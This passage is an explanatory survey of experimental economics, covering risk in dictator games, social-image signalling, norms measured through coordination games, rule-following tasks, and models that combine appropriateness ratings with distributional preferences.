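and otherwise keeps the ticket. Since η can't exceed 1, only someone with β of at least 0.5 ever offers the toss, and even then η has to be high. For α = 1 and β = 0.6, it must be at least 0.875.

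The model can reproduce the order of gift sizes in Amsterdam. Someone with α = 1, β = 0.6 and η = 0.75 gives half of a sum of cash, a 25% chance of the prize when the draws are separate, and nothing when only one person can win. If η is 0.9, she gives half in all three cases.

With a single winner, the model allows a dictator to give the other person only an even chance or no chance. Fehr and Schmidt's original formula had the same problem with cash. Of the 33 dictators in Maryland who shared their chance of being the single winner, 12 gave exactly half, 15 gave less and 6 gave more. The model would allow smaller gifts if the loss rose with the square of the inequality in average payoffs, but Saito's theorem doesn't cover functions of that shape.

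Charness and Rabin's model can be repaired in the same way. In their model, the formula implies that a dictator shares the chance equally if η is above (1 − λ)/(λδ). With λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, that threshold is about 0.83. Charness and Rabin's fitted weights imply λ = 0.42 and δ = 1 when σ is zero. No η is high enough at those values, so their typical participant would keep the whole chance.

### Later experiments on risk

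*Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied what people consider fair after others have taken risks. Many participants looked only at whether people started with equal opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution once the results were known. Many also distinguished between inequality due to luck and inequality due to the risks people chose to take. No single η describes that distinction, because the formula doesn't include who chose the risk.

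*Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment* (Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz, 2023) studied dictators who chose how much to give to recipients whose own wealth was uncertain. A risk-neutral dictator who cares about outcomes should generally change her gift when the recipient's wealth becomes riskier, while one who cares about average payoffs should not. The added risk had no statistically significant effect on gifts, which fits a concern for average payoffs.

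Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing or gambling?*, compared how people gamble alone with how they gamble when someone else has more or less than they do. People took more risk when they were behind, and when they were ahead they behaved much as they did alone. Under expected utility, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no extra risk-taking by people who are behind. Each dollar is worth 1 + α to them until they catch up and 1 − β after that, so they should be more cautious about a gamble that might carry them past the other person.

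## Being watched and following norms

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tested whether people give partly to look fair by using chance to hide what a dictator chose. In their theory, people care about their reputation as well as about fair payoffs. Other economists explain giving by social norms, meaning shared views about what a person ought to do. In both accounts, a person's choice can change while the payoffs stay the same, which distributional models rule out.

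### Hiding behind the computer

Andreoni and Bernheim had students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison work in pairs, with one student in each pair, the dictator, dividing $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient had been left. A computer sometimes overrode the dictator, and observers couldn't tell when. In one version, it imposed a gift of either $1 or $19 with equal probability. Everyone knew how likely an override was. Dictators chose only when they knew their choice would count, so in a distributional model the probability of an override should not affect their choices. The table shows what the 29 dictators in this version did.

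| Chance of an override | Gave nothing | Gave $1 | Gave half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| 75% | 10% | 48% | 34% |

When the computer often overrode dictators' choices, a dictator who gave $1 could expect observers to suspect that the computer had set the amount. At a 75% chance of an override, the computer imposed the $1 gift in 37.5% of cases and dictators chose it in about 12% (48% of the quarter of cases they decided). The computer was therefore responsible for about three in four of the $1 gifts. Keeping the whole $20 would have revealed that the dictator had made the choice, and most dictators who wanted to hide this gave $1 instead.

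In another version, when the computer overrode a dictator's choice, it gave either nothing or everything. The share of dictators who gave nothing rose with the chance of an override, and nobody gave $1. A $1 gift therefore appealed to dictators only when the computer might have made it.

The mirror-image gifts addressed the concern for fair chances. In pilot sessions, dictators who knew that an override would favour them compensated by giving more when they could choose. Making the overrides symmetrical mostly solved this, although one dictator still alternated between giving $1 and $19 so that she and her partner would have equal opportunities.

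### Why people give exactly half

Andreoni and Bernheim had derived these results from a signalling model, in which people choose partly for what their choice tells others about them. If s is the share a dictator gives away, her utility is

U = F(1 − s, m) + t · G(s − 1/2)

F rises with the share the giver keeps and with her image, m. G is highest when the split is even and falls smoothly on either side. The parameter t is how much she cares about fairness. Observers can't see t, so they estimate it from her gift, and m is that estimate.

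If observers could see t, how much a dictator cares about fairness, nobody would give half. As in the squared version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the inequality that remains near an even split is too small to be worth the money it would take to remove it. When t is hidden, a fair-minded dictator gives more than she otherwise would, to distinguish herself from people who care less about fairness and are less willing to give that much. This works only up to an even split. Beyond half, a larger gift makes the payoffs less equal again, which bothers fair-minded people most, so they can't stand out by giving more and all give exactly half.

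The model also explains why few people give slightly less than half. A dictator who gives 49% keeps an extra 1% but looks like one of the less fair-minded people who give smaller shares, and the damage to her image outweighs the gain.

Signalling models usually have many equilibria, and Andreoni and Bernheim single out this one by adding a standard rule about how observers interpret a gift that nobody was expected to make. They acknowledge that the rule has done badly in other experiments. But they derived the effects of the override from the model, including the move from $0 to $1 when the imposed gift changed, before running the experiment to test them. This supports the model much more strongly than fitting it to known results would have.

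The model still has gaps. Even when everyone was watching and no override was possible, 30% of dictators in one version and 17% in the other gave nothing, so some people seem to care little about their image. The model also assumes that an even split is the fair one. When somebody has earned the money, the researcher has to supply a different standard, such as the fairness ideals of Cappelen and colleagues.

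### Who has to be watching

Dictators are ordinarily anonymous to their recipients, but the experimenter can usually see what they did. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues hid dictators' choices from the experimenter too in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991, published in a journal in 1994). Each dictator privately opened an envelope containing ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and took out ten items. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so an envelope returned without money didn't prove that the dictator had been selfish. Dictators gave much less than usual, though some still shared, as some did in the later version that Cherry and colleagues built on.

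Later evidence suggests that being observed by the experimenter matters little. In 2012 Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder varied only whether the experimenter could link choices to people, and found no significant effect in a dictator game, an ultimatum game or a trust game. The earlier procedure differed from an ordinary dictator game in other ways too. For instance, an envelope designed to conceal an empty gift may have suggested to dictators that giving nothing was normal.

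The recipient's view matters more. Andreoni and Bernheim cite an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey in which a third of anonymous dictators kept everything, but none did when dictator and recipient could identify each other. This fits the quiet exits, though reputation can't explain gifts to recipients who would never know about the game.

### Paying people to agree on what is appropriate

People may also give because they think they should, whether or not anyone is watching. Testing this requires measuring the norm separately from the gifts, since a norm inferred from gifts can't explain them. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) did this by asking 199 other people to read a description of a dictator game and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters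 then picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to raters who had given the most common answer in their session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say, whatever their own opinion.

Krupka and Weber scored the four answers −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and took the average as the norm N for that action. A dictator's utility from action a is then

u(a) = β · π(a) + γ · N(a)

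where π is her own payoff, β is the weight on money (unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's β) and γ is the weight on doing what others consider appropriate. The recipient's payoff affects her only through the rating.

They compared two games with the same eleven allocations, from (10, 0) to (0, 10). In the standard game, the dictator starts with all $10. In the other, both people start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Raters judged selfish allocations more harshly when the dictator had to take money to reach them. The table gives the ratings of four allocations and their utilities, calculated with the weights that best fit the choices of 106 dictators, β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858.

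| Allocation | Rating, standard game | Utility | Rating, both start with $5 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | −0.80 | 5.07 | −0.90 | 4.89 |
| (8, 2) | −0.44 | 4.43 | −0.67 | 4.00 |
| (6, 4) | 0.14 | 4.20 | −0.09 | 3.77 |
| (5, 5) | 0.87 | 4.90 | 0.93 | 5.01 |

In the standard game, keeping everything is worth 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07, more than the 4.90 from an even split. When both players start with $5, keeping everything is worth 4.89 and an even split 5.01. So a person with these weights keeps all the money in the first game and splits it evenly in the second, although the possible payoffs are identical.

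The differences in utility are small, and Krupka and Weber, like Charness and Rabin, assume that people choose options with higher utility more often, but not always. The next table compares the predicted choices with what dictators did. The remaining dictators left the recipient with more than half.

| Recipient ends with | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Both start with $5, predicted | Both start with $5, actual |
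|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |

The formula gets the pattern right but predicts less than half of the increase in even splits. The experimenter did not know how much each of these dictators gave, yet they gave $2.46 on average in the standard game, about the usual amount. Krupka and Weber suggest that they were relatively generous for a private setting because their recipients were classmates.

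### Predicting other games

Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for dictator games that other researchers had already run and compared the ratings with the published choices. For the game with optional entry by Lazear and colleagues, raters scored keeping all $10 at −0.80 in the ordinary version and staying out with the same $10 at only −0.07. With the weights above, staying out is worth 6.43 and the best available division about 5.07, so the formula predicts that nearly half of the dictators stay out, but a majority did.

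The ratings also help explain List's results. Raters scored doing nothing at −0.75 when dictators could only give, but at −0.26 when they could also take $1. At the same weights, this makes doing nothing more attractive by the equivalent of about $1.40, even though its payoffs are unchanged. For the experiment with hidden payoffs, the formula predicts that many dictators stay ignorant and fewer choose fairly.

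These predictions used weights from a different experiment. The distributional models can't match them, since they predict no change in most of these cases. But the weights don't carry over exactly. In the $10 games, people would give up about $5.70 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. In List's game, where dictators divided $5, the figure was $2.67, and weights from the $10 games predicted too much fairness. Krupka and Weber expect that much larger sums would require different weights again.

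A more basic limit is that every new game needs new ratings. The formula predicts choices from ratings, but it doesn't predict that people will judge doing nothing more kindly once taking becomes possible. Cox and colleagues, by contrast, use moral reference points to try to derive such shifts from the menu. Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, tries to derive norms from preferences by combining self-interest, a moral concern of the kind Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use, and attitudes to sacrificing more or less than others. Until a theory of this kind predicts ratings well, the norm account can explain a new game only after somebody has measured the norms in it.

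### Are the ratings independent of the choices?

In the standard game, 83% of raters called an even split very appropriate, but only 15% of dictators chose it. This gap is evidence against the objection that raters merely guess what dictators will do, and that their ratings therefore predict choices without explaining them. The ratings predict choices only when the formula combines them with the dictator's interest in money.

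Raters could also agree on something other than a norm, since the game pays them for any answer that matches. Two checks are reassuring. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, found that dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game gave much the same ratings. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where customs are known to differ between countries. According to Krupka and Weber's account of an earlier version, students born abroad gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their own country, and the differences followed the known customs.

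The ratings are therefore reasonably independent of the raters' own choices and interests, but they still depend on payoffs, because people judge an action partly by the division it produces. Even a distributional model might do well if it used ratings in place of money, so it is hard to tell from allocation choices alone whether a dictator cares about the recipient or about the norm.

### Waiting at a red light

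One way around this problem is to measure how much a person cares about rules in a task that affects nobody else. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) uses a task in which a participant moves a stick figure past five traffic lights on a screen. She starts with €8 and loses 8 cents for every second she takes. Each light turns green five seconds after the figure arrives, but she can walk on at any time. The instructions include the line "the rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green". Obeying costs her about €2 and helps nobody, so both the Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models predict that she will walk straight through.

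When the instructions included a sentence about the rule, 62.5% of participants waited at every light. Without that sentence, only 12.5% did. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a simpler version with a single light in online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic task, 55% to 70% obeyed, though they were alone and anonymous and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

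Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then had the same people play other games. Among 67 dictators dividing €16, those who had waited longer gave somewhat more (correlation 0.19, significant at the 10% level only in a one-sided test). The seven who had waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the seven who had waited least. In the ultimatum game, waiting time was almost unrelated to the lowest offer a responder would accept (correlation 0.03).

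The clearest result came from groups of four who could pay into a common pot for ten rounds. When the experimenters secretly grouped the people who had waited longest with each other, contributions held up and were 64% of the maximum in the last round. In groups of people who had waited least, they fell to 29%. In mixed groups, a person's waiting time didn't predict her contributions, which suggests that the waiting task doesn't simply measure kindness. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, and that it survives only among people who care about norms.

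Kimbrough and Vostroknutov regard the distributional models as special cases of norm-following, which succeed when the norm built into the formula is the one people have in mind. The common-pot results support this, but the dictator results are weak. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.19 with giving, so it accounts for roughly 4% of the differences between dictators. The waiting task is a crude measure, since most people hit its maximum. A later task, in which people put balls into the less profitable of two buckets because a rule told them to, had a correlation of 0.41 with giving. Some participants may also have waited to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this and argue that complying with an experimenter's wishes is itself a form of norm-following.

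### Sympathy and commitment

If some dictators give to follow a norm, as people do when they wait at a red light, their gifts may not show any concern for the recipient. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. A person acts from sympathy if other people's welfare affects her own, so that helping them makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if she chooses something because she thinks it right, even though she expects it to leave her worse off than an available alternative. In Sen's example, someone who opposes torture because the thought of it makes her sick acts from sympathy, while someone who doesn't feel worse but thinks it wrong and is ready to act against it acts from commitment.

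Sympathy is the natural interpretation of the social-welfare preferences in Charness and Rabin's model. A dictator with a high ρ gives because she prefers the resulting allocation, and economists would normally conclude that giving made her better off. That conclusion doesn't follow if she gives out of commitment, because she may choose (5, 5) even though she would have been happier with (10, 0).

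The term γN in Krupka and Weber's formula could stand for guilt that the giver avoids, which affects her welfare, or for a duty that she accepts at a cost to her welfare. The same choices would fit either reading. But neither is a preference for the recipient's welfare as such. Raters didn't treat a larger gift as always better, for instance. They rated giving away all $10 only 0.18 on average, compared with 0.87 for an even split, and a quarter of them called giving it all away very inappropriate.

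Sympathy and commitment do not easily explain the quiet exits. A sympathetic dictator would care that leaving gives the recipient nothing, and a dictator committed to sharing would be unlikely to think that leaving freed her from the duty. Either motive could explain why other dictators stayed and gave when they could have left.

### Norms and payoffs in one formula

In *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, Carpenter and Robbett (2022) test social preferences against norms by adding ratings of social appropriateness to Charness and Rabin's formula. They recruited 399 people online to make 45 choices between pairs of allocations, and another 199 to rate the options by Krupka and Weber's method. Without the ratings, the estimates implied that the average person would give up about 52 cents so that someone worse off gained a dollar. With the ratings, the figure fell to about 32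 cents, so more than a third of the apparent concern for people who are worse off seems to reflect norms.

The estimated amount people would give up to follow norms also fell once the formula included the other person's payoff. The average person would give up $0.80 to $1 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one, compared with about $5 in Krupka and Weber's estimates. The tasks differ, but part of that $5 was probably concern for the recipient, which the appropriateness ratings also captured.

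Carpenter and Robbett then let the data sort people into types. The table shows the weights for people who could not hide their choices.

| Type | Share | ρ without ratings | ρ with ratings | Weight on norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | 52% | 0.55 | 0.53 | close to zero |
| Norm followers | 42% | 0.10 | −0.08 | large |
| Averse to being behind | 6% | −0.11 | −0.51 | uncertain |

About half of the participants cared a great deal about poorer people whatever the norm. Most of the others had looked like mild altruists, but their concern for poorer people disappeared once the formula included ratings. In Sen's terms, the first group's giving looks like sympathy, while the second group's could be commitment or a wish to avoid guilt.

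Norms don't explain why people help someone who is already ahead of them. Raters thought it slightly more appropriate for a chooser who was behind to keep her money, but σ, the weight such choosers put on the other person's payoff, was about 0.08 whether or not the model included the ratings. This supports Charness and Rabin's claim that people value a larger total.

The distributional model also described these choices well. Adding ratings improved the log-likelihood only from −2,887.8 to −2,884.1 over 8,730 choices, and the formula without them scored better on one standard measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily. In a second group, a computer might make the selfish choice if the participant was slow, as in the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang. The ratings helped more there, but ρ without ratings was almost the same in both groups (0.336 and 0.339). However, all 45 choices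 were between plain allocations of unearned money, with no option to take or to leave. The distributional models were built for these conditions, and the norm account adds most when the menu or the origin of the money changes.
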